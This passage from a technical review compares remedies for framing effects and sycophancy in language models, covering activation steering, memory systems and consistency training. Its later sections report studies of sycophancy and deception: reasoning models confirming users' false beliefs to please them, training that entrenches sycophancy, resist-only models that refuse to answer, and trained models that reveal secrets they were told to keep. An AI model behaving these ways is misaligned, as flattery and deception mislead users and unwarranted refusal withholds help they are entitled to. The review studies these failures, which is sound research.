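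Two comparisons help to judge whether VALIGN acts specifically on framing. Before any remedy, plain paraphrases flipped 18% to 23% of Llama's decisions. With VALIGN, framing flipped only about 13%, so the method must have made Llama steadier in general. Measuring paraphrases again under VALIGN would show how much of the gain is specific to framing. In the second comparison, adding random noise to the activations raised the average flip rate to about 36% on all three models, which suggests that VALIGN's directions matter more than those from Huang and colleagues. But noise that changes from run to run can itself cause flips, so a fixed random direction would be a fairer control.

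Some base figures also differ between the paper's tables. The total flip rates agree, but flips with a large shift in answer probabilities make up 19.3% of Llama's original decisions in one table and 11.2% in another. VALIGN's figure is 9.8%, so it either roughly halved the most serious flips or reduced them only slightly.

### What VALIGN does to accuracy

Questions from two of FRAGILE's sources have correct answers, so Hwang and colleagues could check accuracy on them. The table shows accuracy on framed questions with VALIGN and, in brackets, the change in points compared with accuracy on the same questions without VALIGN.

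| Questions and framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage, temporal | 50.0% (+0.2) | 52.5% (+6.7) | 54.2% (+4.2) |
| Medical triage, vividness | 50.0% (+8.2) | 53.0% (+1.8) | 45.8% (+2.3) |
| Role conflict, value-tinted | 48.1% (−7.9) | 42.1% (−18.8) | 62.4% (+5.6) |
| Role conflict, temporal | 50.4% (−14.3) | 62.4% (−0.4) | 71.4% (+16.5) |
| Role conflict, vividness | 54.5% (−4.9) | 62.8% (0.0) | 60.2% (+1.2) |

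Accuracy rose on every triage test, but the role-conflict results ranged from a loss of 18.8 points to a gain of 16.5. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the answers to role-conflict questions depend on which obligation is stronger, and that pushing a model toward its own values may interfere with judging this.

Llama had by far the largest drop in flips, but this may reflect a bias toward one answer letter. Its accuracy was within 5 points of 50% on all five tests. FRAGILE presents each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the same letter would score 50% and never flip. Llama still flipped in 13% of cases, so it did not always pick the same letter, but a fixed push to the activations could easily favor one. Counting how often Llama chose each letter would test this. Qwen's gains are more convincing because its accuracy rose well above 50% as its flips fell.

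### What these methods require

Like fine-tuning, these methods are unavailable to most users of commercial systems because they require access to the model's internals. Irpan and colleagues consider BCT easier for developers to use than ACT, because it works with ordinary fine-tuning software and doesn't require reading activations.

Editing also requires choosing a layer and a strength, and the layer where a probe does best may not be the best one to edit. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probes from Huang and colleagues usually did best at layer 40, but steering worked best at layers 10 to 15. Hwang and colleagues instead ranked each layer on three measures, including how far apart its activations were for decisions that flipped and decisions that did not. They used 400 scenarios kept out of the main tests, and chose layers about two-thirds of the way through each model.

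The developer has to repeat this work for each model. The bias directions in Llama and Qwen were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.01, and a probe trained on one model did no better than guessing on the other.

Directions may not work on new frames either. VALIGN's four framing directions come from temporal and vivid wording, and it was tested on the same kinds of framing, alone or combined with value-tinted text. Gain and loss wording would probably need its own directions, taken from frame pairs. Hwang and colleagues also tried steering methods from research by Marco Valentino and colleagues on content effects, where a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. They report that these methods made framing sensitivity worse, so a direction that helps with one bias can be useless or harmful for another.

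VALIGN's two edits need very little computation. In a model with 8 billion parameters and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, they take fewer than 100,000 arithmetic operations per prompt, while processing a single token takes about 16 billion. Such edits are also easier to adjust or switch off than changes made by training.

VALIGN may also work less well for written advice. It edits the model's activations only at the last token of the prompt, and the models in its main tests answered with a single token, so the edit came just before the decision. In a longer reply, each new token can draw on the framed words again through attention. A developer could repeat the edit at every token, but the losses in Qwen came from steering at every token, so the model's general ability would have to be checked again.

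## Memory for comparing answers across conversations

A model that receives each wording in a separate conversation cannot detect that its answers differ. A patient might ask on Monday about a treatment with a 60% chance of working, ask on Thursday about its 40% chance of not working, and get opposite advice, because nothing from the first conversation reaches the second. A memory system saves text from earlier conversations and adds relevant parts to later prompts, which could in principle let the model compare the two answers.

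### What the memory has to do

A memory remedy for framing needs four steps:

1. **Store.** Rewrite the question in a neutral form and save it with the answer and the reasons.
2. **Recognize.** Rewrite each new question the same way and search for an equivalent one.
3. **Compare.** Check whether the new answer agrees with the stored one.
4. **Resolve.** If they disagree, choose between them or work out a new answer.

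For the treatment, the record would contain the decision to make, both probabilities, the relevant facts about the patient, the advice, and the reason for it. It would also need a date, because the facts may change.

The first step is canonicalization, and a developer who can do it reliably may not need the other three. Zhang and colleagues used it without a memory, and the only difference left between the two frames was noise. A developer could still add a memory to remove that noise by reusing a stored answer, or to tell the user that the advice has changed.

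A separate memory for each user can catch contradictions in the advice one person receives, but not when two people each ask the same question once, in different words. Catching those requires a shared memory, so the system would use one patient's records to answer another's question.

### BeliefBank

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind. It leaves a question-answering model called Macaw unchanged and stores the model's answers outside it. Each stored belief has a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight from 0 to 1 based on the model's confidence. Constraints link the beliefs. For example, one might be that if X is a dog, X has a tail, with a penalty of 0.8 for breaking the rule.

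After each batch of questions, a solver looks for the labels with the lowest total penalty:

penalty = λ × (weights of the answers it flips) + (weights of the constraints it leaves violated)

The factor λ sets how much the model's own answers count against the constraints. Computer scientists call this a weighted MaxSAT problem.

In one case, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose these answers have weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, and λ is 1. One constraint, with weight 0.8, is that trees are plants. Two more, with weight 1 each, are that plants are not vertebrates and that vertebrates are not plants.

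| Solver's choice | Flipped answers | Violated constraints | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three answers | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Not a vertebrate | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Not a plant | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Neither a plant nor a tree | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The other four combinations each have a penalty of at least 1.7, so the solver's output is that a pine is not a vertebrate. Without the belief about trees, which supports the correct answer "plant", the solver would have flipped that answer instead, because the model's confidence in it was lower.

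BeliefBank also feeds stored beliefs back to the model, Macaw. It adds three beliefs to each new question, choosing those that would clash most with a possible answer. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but with the added belief that a swallow is not a fish, it answered that they do not.

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on true-or-false statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 constraints. They defined consistency as the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfy, and measured accuracy with F1.

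| System, after all ten batches | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| With feedback | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| With both | 86.6% | 97.0% |

Macaw answered yes too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Rules that an animal cannot belong to two groups catch this kind of error, so a model with other weaknesses might gain less. The solver also made mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but rats, like cats, have tails and catch mice, and enough of these weak constraints made the solver flip the answer.

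The researchers supplied BeliefBank with sentences and the constraints between them, so it did not have to recognize equivalent questions. Advice also has fewer constraints than facts about animals. A frame pair has only one, that the two answers should match. If the model answers yes with confidence 0.8 under gain wording and no with confidence 0.6 under loss wording, the solver will keep the yes. But Zhang and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own confidence also differed between the two wordings, so the frame can influence which answer the solver keeps.

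### Newer designs

Most recent systems keep an external store of text. Mem0 has a language model extract short facts from conversations, while Zep arranges them in a graph that records when each fact became true and when another replaced it. *PACMI* (2026) is closer to BeliefBank because it tracks which memories remain valid when new evidence arrives. But it needs a language model to infer how the evidence affects each memory, which adds a source of error that BeliefBank avoided.

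*TOKI* (2026) points out that a language model asked to settle the same contradiction twice may favor a different statement the second time. It also cites a finding that models from seven families failed to resolve up to 42% of contradictions between sessions.

*Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) comes closest to the first step. Its method rewrites each memory before storing it, making conditions and dates explicit and recording emotional tone in a separate field. The aim is for different models to interpret the same memory alike. In a test with 176 invented memories and models from three families, consistency on emotional content rose by 0.050 (uncorrected p = 0.010, or about 0.06 after correcting for six comparisons). There was no significant gain on factual content.

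Other researchers build memory into the model itself. *Structured Memory Mechanisms for Stable Context Representation in Large Language Models* (Xing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes adding vectors that the model learns to write, read and gradually forget. The paper reports a consistency score above 0.85 early in a dialogue, but does not explain how the score was calculated. It compares the method with models as old as GPT-2, so the results deserve little weight.

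A third approach trains the content of a text into the model's weights. In October 2026, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, had a model read a text, write questions that the text would help with, and answer them while it could still see the text. A copy of the model then learned to produce similar outputs and activations without the text. Training changed only new parameters added to the MLPs. Cortex's two main measures are

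consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) / (score with the text − original score)

retention rate = score after training / original score, on unrelated questions

If a model scores 20% without a text, 80% with it and 74% after training, the consolidation rate is 54/60, or 90%. After 50 successive factual edits, a 14-billion-parameter model had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. An earlier editing method, AlphaEdit, had a consolidation rate of 22.7% and a retention rate of 96.0%.

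Cortex could teach a model to work out both probabilities before giving advice, which would be a form of consistency training. But it does not compare past answers, and advice stored in the weights would be harder to inspect, date or delete than a text record. Its tests covered facts, programming interfaces, personas, suppressed knowledge and agents' experience, but not frame pairs.

No published study appears to have tested any memory remedy on gain and loss frames. Researchers usually exclude memory from framing experiments. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), for example, started a new session for every trial and kept no history. This is the right way to measure framing, but it can't show whether memory would reduce the effect.

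Memory benchmarks mostly test whether a system can find a stored fact, so they do not fill the gap. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them. In 47% to 66% of all cases, the system failed to retrieve the evidence and answered wrongly, while in only 6% to 14% it retrieved the evidence and still answered wrongly. Scores also depend on the grading method. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), the same answers scored 32% by word overlap and 60% with a generous language-model judge.

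### Matching the wrong questions

Frames are unusually hard to match, because a small change in wording can reverse the facts while a larger one leaves them alone.

| Stored question | New question | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|
| "60% chance that it will work" | "40% chance that it will not work" | Yes |
| "60% chance that it will work" | "60% chance that it will not work" | No |

Many systems convert each question into an embedding, a vector meant to represent its meaning, and match questions whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a company's data assistant that reuses stored answers. Questions about revenue growth and revenue decline often had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. In a test of 200 deliberately difficult queries, similarity alone would have accepted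 all 146 that needed a different answer. Adding further checks eliminated these errors while keeping 47 of the 54 true matches.

Better matching rules cannot always solve this, because embeddings can lose the information that separates two questions (*Similarity Is Not Validity*, 2026). In an extreme case reported in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), the caching system GPTCache was tested on prompts with the same structure but different details, and every match it made was wrong.

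One of the data assistant's checks looks for reversed meaning, such as growth and decline. A simple check of this kind could fail to match two framings of the same question, because one says "will work" and the other says "will not work". It would be safer to calculate the chance of success in each question first, then compare those numbers along with the decision and the other facts.

### When the first answer sticks

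Reusing a stored answer makes advice consistent, but it can preserve a bad answer. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely current models follow past decisions. The models decided refund and insurance requests under written policies after seeing three similar past cases. The requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when shown no past cases.

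One customer requested a refund for a game they had bought nine days earlier and played for three hours before an update removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six runs when the past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve". Across paraphrases of nine public policies, changing the recorded decisions raised approval by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate DeepSeek run, the effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but only 9 when they resembled a different request.

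A stored answer to the other half of a frame pair would be an even closer match, so the model would probably follow it, and the two answers would agree whether or not the first was good. Yao and colleagues also found that past cases still affected the model's decisions when the cases' own decisions were hidden. DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower after cases whose facts supported approval than after cases whose facts supported denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison.

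Errors can also spread from one record to the next. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on household, shopping and science tasks. Across nine combinations of task and model, agents that stored general lessons succeeded 49% of the time on average, and those that stored only records of what happened succeeded 54% of the time. Agents that kept the records, worked out fresh guidance when needed and then discarded that guidance reached 60%. This suggests storing the facts of a question and treating old advice as something to check, although the records can still contain actions based on bad guidance.

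### Which wording came first

Suppose a model says yes 80% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording, and the memory always reuses the first answer. A user who starts with the gain wording has an 80% chance of hearing yes both times, while one who starts with the loss wording has a 40% chance. Each user gets consistent advice, but the 40-point gap between the two starting wordings remains. If all users shared one memory, the answer given to the first person would be reused for everyone who asked later.

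Even an answer to a different question can influence a model's next answer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a yes or no as the model's own reply to one question, then asked another about the same subject. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. In 22 open models, the inserted reply changed the probability of yes to the second question, moving some answers toward the inserted reply and others away from it. Removing a single direction from the activations eliminated at least 83% of the effect.

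A memory system can avoid some of this by having the model answer the new question before it sees the old answer. If the two answers conflict, showing the model both conversations may not be enough to resolve the conflict, because GPT-4o-mini still showed a large framing gap after reading both wordings in the card experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand. The model could instead answer a neutral version of the question that states both probabilities, but then canonicalization would be resolving the conflict rather than memory.

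### Old records and private details

The correct answer to a question can change between conversations. For example, a user who could afford a risky investment in spring may have lost their job by autumn. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models recognize that new information has invalidated an old memory when nobody says so directly, and the best system scored 55.2%. A model may also answer incorrectly after the memory system retrieves the newer record. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the memory system A-Mem retrieved both the old and the updated preference in 99% of cases, but Qwen3 8B then answered only 24% of those cases correctly.

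Accurate, relevant memories can also mislead. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses conversation histories designed to make a model repeat an earlier approach where it no longer applies. In one, a user angrily criticized the model for recommending epinephrine for a child with a rare condition, and the model later refused to recommend it for an otherwise healthy child who needed it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% without memory and at most 71% with any of five memory methods. Because the benchmark tests cases designed to mislead, memory should do less harm in ordinary conversations.

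Questions about health and money also leave sensitive records. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends storing as little as possible, restricting access, setting retention periods, and letting users correct or delete both memories and the links between them. Deletion is especially hard if one user's answer has already influenced another's.

### Stored opinions and agreement with the user

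A memory that contains the user's opinions can make a model more sycophantic. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to the one that matched the user's mistake.

| How GPT-5.2 received the earlier conversation | Science questions | Moral questions |
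|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The full conversation did little harm, so Bensal and colleagues mainly attribute the problem to extracting short notes from it. Extraction can preserve the user's mistake but omit the assistant's correction. On moral questions, Mem0's rate averaged about 42% even when the assistant had objected, but fell to 7% when the user had accepted the correction. Memories of correct beliefs also helped models fix wrong answers, so the problem is how strongly models follow the notes, whether the notes are right or wrong.

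The same extraction could preserve a frame. After a loss-worded question, a memory system might save a note that the user is worried the treatment will not work. That note would bring the loss frame into later conversations, even if the user switched to neutral wording.

Warnings about using memory only partly help. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek V4 Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full dialogue in the prompt, it then handled conflicts between memory and evidence 32% better. But it used valid preferences 13% to 21% worse across four setups. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered its average performance by 10% to 28% in all four setups.

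### Memory compared with asking both frames at once

Suppose rewriting a question and answering it each take one model call, and a fraction h of questions have a match in memory.

| Method | Average calls | Protects the first question? | Needs stored records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalize, then answer | 2 | Yes | No |
| Write the other frame, ask both and average | 3 | Yes | No |
| Canonicalize and reuse any stored answer | 2 − h | No | Yes |
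| Canonicalize, answer afresh, then compare | 2 + h | No | Yes |

The "No" entries refer to the memory itself, and any protection for the first question comes from canonicalization. The count for averaging assumes that the model's answer probabilities are available. The memory methods also have to search the store.

Reusing answers saves the most when many people ask the same thing. The company data assistant found a match for 35% to 40% of queries, which would reduce the average to about 1.6 calls. It returned a stored answer in 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for a new one, although that assistant's new answers also required searching documents or a database. Personal medical and financial questions differ in more details and would match less often. At a match rate of 2%, reuse would save one call in every hundred, and the developer would still have to store, update and protect everyone's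 records.

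## When resistance to wording goes too far

A memory that reuses old advice can fail when the facts change, and a model trained to ignore wording can fail similarly within one conversation. If a patient adds that a recent scan shows the treatment is less likely to work, the advice should change, but a model that has learned to give the same answer however the prompt is worded may ignore the scan result.

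Consistency training has no built-in protection against this. Pres and colleagues define invariance as

f(g(x)) = f(x)

where x is a prompt, g is a change to it, and f is the model's answer. A model can meet this condition perfectly by ignoring everything that g adds. Developers try to train only on changes that should not matter, such as a user's unsupported guess, but the model may learn to ignore useful remarks too. Pres and colleagues also describe equivariance, in which a change to the prompt should change the answer in a particular way:

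f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

If g adds to the prompt that the patient is allergic to the drug, for example, g′ changes the answer from "yes" to "no". BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT train only for invariance.

### Selectivity

Selectivity means resisting misleading wording or cues while still responding to informative ones. The table shows what happens when a user suggests the right answer to a multiple-choice question that the model would otherwise get wrong, or a wrong answer to one it would otherwise get right.

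| User's suggestion | Model follows it | Model resists it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Corrects its mistake | Keeps its mistake |
| Wrong | Gives up a correct answer | Keeps its correct answer |

A selective model follows correct suggestions and resists wrong ones. If a test contains only wrong suggestions, a model that ignores every suggestion gets a perfect score.

A model can be selective without knowing the answer, by considering how plausible the suggestion is. Suppose users are right with probability r and otherwise pick one of the K − 1 wrong options at random. After a user suggests option X, Bayes' rule gives

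P(a | X) ∝ P(a) × r, if a is X

P(a | X) ∝ P(a) × (1 − r) / (K − 1), if a is another option

The next table uses four options and r = 50%.

| Option | Before any suggestion | After "I think it is B" | After "I think it is D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 24% | 33% |
| B | 35% | 62% | 29% |
| C | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| D | 10% | 6% | 25% |

Suppose a model favors answer A, considers B almost as likely, and considers D unlikely. It should switch to B if the user suggests B, but stay with A if the user suggests D. It will sometimes follow a wrong suggestion or resist a right one, because plausible answers can be wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore argue that an evaluator should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct.

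### Right and wrong cues lose influence together

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Prakhar Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) compares BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT on the same data. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and from 2024. Each of the 1,213 training questions came with a suggested answer, and 239 of those suggestions were right.

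Gupta and colleagues measured how often a wrong cue makes the model give up a correct answer for the suggested one (harmful-cue following) and how often a right cue makes it correct a wrong answer (helpful-cue following). On new questions with the kind of cue used in training, harmful-cue following fell from 49% to between 9% and 26% for Gemma, and from 56% to between 4% and 35% for Llama.

They then tested right and wrong cues on 400 questions, using six wordings and four positions. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell.

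| Model and method | Fall in harmful-cue following | Fall in helpful-cue following | Helpful fall ÷ harmful fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 25.2 | 30.9 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 37.7 | 41.6 | 1.10 |
| Llama, BCT | 4.1 | 14.6 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 18.6 | 24.7 | 1.33 |
| Llama, attention matching | 17.1 | 23.2 | 1.36 |
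| Llama, RMCT | 38.0 | 47.3 | 1.24 |

By their criterion, a selective method would have a ratio of at most 0.5. Llama BCT has an extreme ratio because it barely reduced harmful-cue following. The other ratios slightly exaggerate the imbalance, because the models followed helpful cues more often to begin with, so that rate had further to fall. Relative to their starting rates, helpful-cue following fell 0.84 to 1.06 times as much as harmful-cue following.

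The two rates also come from different questions, those the model first answered correctly and those it first got wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong cues on the same questions, all of which the model got wrong without a cue. When the cue came before the answer options, ACT reduced how often Llama followed right cues from 66% to 18%, and wrong cues from 57% to 15%. Across all methods and both models, the drop for right cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

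The models also had little selectivity to lose. Before training, they followed right cues on 58% to 66% of these questions and wrong cues on 56% to 59%. They had got all these questions wrong, so they may have known too little to judge the cues. Stronger models might start out more selective, and the experiment cannot show whether training would preserve that.

Whether losing both kinds of influence is harmful depends on how often users are right. If a is the model's accuracy without cues, c the share of cues that are right, and Δ the fall in each rate, then approximately

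change in accuracy = (1 − c) × a × Δharmful − c × (1 − a) × Δhelpful

Llama's accuracy without cues was about 55%. Given the falls for ACT, training would raise its accuracy on questions with cues by 6 points if users were right 20% of the time, as in the training data. It would barely change accuracy if users were right half the time, and would lower it by 7 points if they were right 80% of the time. A test with only wrong cues would show a clear benefit in all three cases.

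An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the loss either, because its questions contain no cues. On the main test set, training lowered accuracy on questions without cues by at most 5 points. On a separate MMLU test, Gemma's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 51.2% after BCT but stayed about the same after ACT and attention matching, although those two methods had also reduced the effect of right cues.

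Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its target answers. One version applied the Bayes formula above, assuming that cues were right 50% or 80% of the time. This probably put too much trust in the cues, since only about 20% were right in the training data. Another version used the correct answers to choose the targets. It kept the model's answer when that answer was right, corrected it when the cue was right, and dropped the other questions. On Gemma, this still reduced the effect of right cues slightly more than that of wrong ones, with a ratio of 1.06. Wang and colleagues did better with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, which raised accuracy under both right and wrong cues.

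### New positions and a preference for one letter

In training, every cue came before the question. The next table shows how much harmful-cue following each method removed when the cue came before the question and when it came later in the prompt. A negative number means that training made the model follow wrong cues more often.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
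|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 91.2% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, attention matching | 92.0% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

Cues after the options are stronger to begin with, but this does not explain the difference. Among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after. Training BCT with cues in all four positions made it work on cues at the end of the prompt too, but it remained unselective. On Llama, it also removed only about half as much harmful-cue following when the cue came first.

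RMCT seems to depend least on the cue's position, but for Gemma this is mostly an artifact of a preference for answering D that it developed during RMCT. A model that nearly always answers D will appear to resist any cue for A, B or C, wherever the cue appears. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model favored. By this count, RMCT removed only 18% of harmful-cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end. Gemma's accuracy without cues had not fallen, so that measure did not reveal the preference for D.

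The training also left in place the attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with those from the same prompt without the cue, they corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Doing the same with random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. With ACT and attention matching, most of the improvement came from changes in earlier layers. The training therefore seems to weaken the signal that reaches these heads without teaching the model to judge whether the suggestion is right.

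### Teaching a model when to change its answer

A developer can instead train a model on examples of both resisting and accepting a challenge, as Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it and the conversation that followed contained more correct answers. They then trained both models and the larger Llama 3.1 70B to prefer the higher-scoring replies, which sometimes held firm and sometimes accepted a correction.

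The table shows accuracy in conversations where another speaker challenged a right answer with a wrong one, or a wrong answer with a right one.

| Model and training | Right answer challenged | Wrong answer challenged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
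| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance made the 8B model keep right answers twice as often, but it accepted corrections only a third as often. The 70B figures are harder to interpret because some of the resist-only models began refusing to answer questions. A test that measured only resistance would not have revealed the problem. For example, on a benchmark of attempts to spread misinformation, the resist-only 70B model adopted the false claim 15% of the time, compared with 23% for the balanced model and 61% without training.

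Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined when the balanced 8B model switched answers. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative. The model had apparently learned to compare how plausible the two answers were, much as in the Bayes example.

These conversations tested whether the model accepted another speaker's answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters responded to evidence. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right answer.

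On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure reduced how often the model gave up correct answers by 32.9 points, but also reduced how often it used the notes to correct wrong answers by 53.7 points. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced how often the model gave up correct answers by 41.9 points, while its use of the notes rose by 9.6 points. The harm therefore varies considerably between tasks, and Ma and colleagues count some losses of 3 points or less as trade-offs.

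Training for both goals together improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty of improving both partly to the fact that many of the same neurons and attention heads affected both behaviors. Every note supported the correct answer, so a model that followed any note it was given would have scored perfectly on using evidence. A complete test would also include misleading notes.

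The same trade-off appears in much newer models. Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with suggestions that were right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Opus still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet adopted 98%. System prompts warning the models against deferring to users also made them follow reliable sources less often, although the prompts mentioned only users.

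### Ignoring the rest of the prompt

Training a model to resist suggestions can also make it resist other instructions. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) examines two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. These models often confirmed false beliefs when told to please the user, though they contradicted the same beliefs when asked neutrally. As in BCT, the training target was each model's own response to the neutral question, including its reasoning.

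The training reduced such deception from 66.6% to 0.7% for QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and barely changed their scores on GSM8K and MMLU. But Tang and Khanna found a side effect they call context blindness.

| Ability | QwQ, before → after | DeepSeek-R1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| System-prompt instructions followed | 94.2% → 74.8% | 82.4% → 54.8% |
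| Reasoning under pressure mentions the user | 99.8% → 34% | 91.1% → 14% |

In the secret-keeping tests, the system prompt might include an instruction to keep a surprise from someone, and the trained model would reveal the surprise. The problem did not show up on GSM8K and MMLU because their questions come without a system prompt.

Tang and Khanna largely avoided these losses with two changes. They began the target reasoning with a short note acknowledging the pressure and declining to be influenced by it. They also trained the models on ordinary system prompts, including some with secrets to keep. QwQ then kept 28 of 30 secrets and followed 93.6% of instructions, while its deception rate stayed at 1.0%.

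Both models still agreed with users who were right less often than before training. On questions that QwQ could not answer alone, it accepted 82% of right suggestions and 58% of wrong ones before training, and 30% and 4% after the improved training. Tang and Khanna argue that this is reasonable because the model cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones on these questions. But QwQ accepted right suggestions more often even before training, so it must have been able to tell them apart to some extent. Training left the gap between the two rates at about 25 points but made the model accept far fewer suggestions of either kind.

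Consistency training can also strengthen a fault the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani first fine-tuned open models to confirm users' correct arithmetic. This made the models sycophantic, and they confirmed wrong arithmetic too. ACT then increased sycophancy by 18.8 points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by 10.0 points, but the direction varied too much between runs to establish a clear effect.

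This is surprising because both methods take their targets from prompts that omit the user's answer. Africa and Mani explain that the models were already so sycophantic that even these targets were often sycophantic. But their example of such a prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so there is no user's answer to agree with. The explanation works only if the models produced praise or agreement without being given an answer. The problem may also be limited to some models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but had almost no effect on versions already trained to follow instructions.

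### Should framing effects disappear?

Most of these experiments used cues and questions with correct answers. For gain and loss frames, researchers also disagree about how a model should respond. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) introduced WildFrame, a collection of 1,000 real texts with a clear positive or negative sentiment. They rewrote each text in a more positive or negative light and compared how people and eleven language models judged its sentiment. All the models responded in a human-like way, with correlations of at least 0.52, and positive rewriting influenced both people and models more than negative rewriting did. Lior and colleagues ask whether developers should preserve these human-like responses or remove them to make models fairer and more consistent.

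How much a model should resist wording depends partly on the task. Wording is part of a text's sentiment, so a model that judges sentiment should notice that "the train was on time nine days out of ten" sounds more satisfied than "the train was late one day out of ten". A model used to predict how the public will react to a health campaign should also respond to framing as people do. Neither case is a reason for a model to let wording change its medical advice.

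The case for invariance is strongest when the stakes are high. Two patients with the same condition and the same goals should get the same recommendation, even if one copied the success rate from a leaflet and the other copied the failure rate. If the wording affects the advice, patients may not know to correct for it, and a company selling a treatment or an investment can influence the advice by choosing how to state the odds.

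The main argument against making models resistant to wording is Sher and McKenzie's point that a speaker's choice of frame can reveal information, such as a patient's fear of failure. Advice that ignored this fear could be consistent across wordings but unsuitable for the patient.

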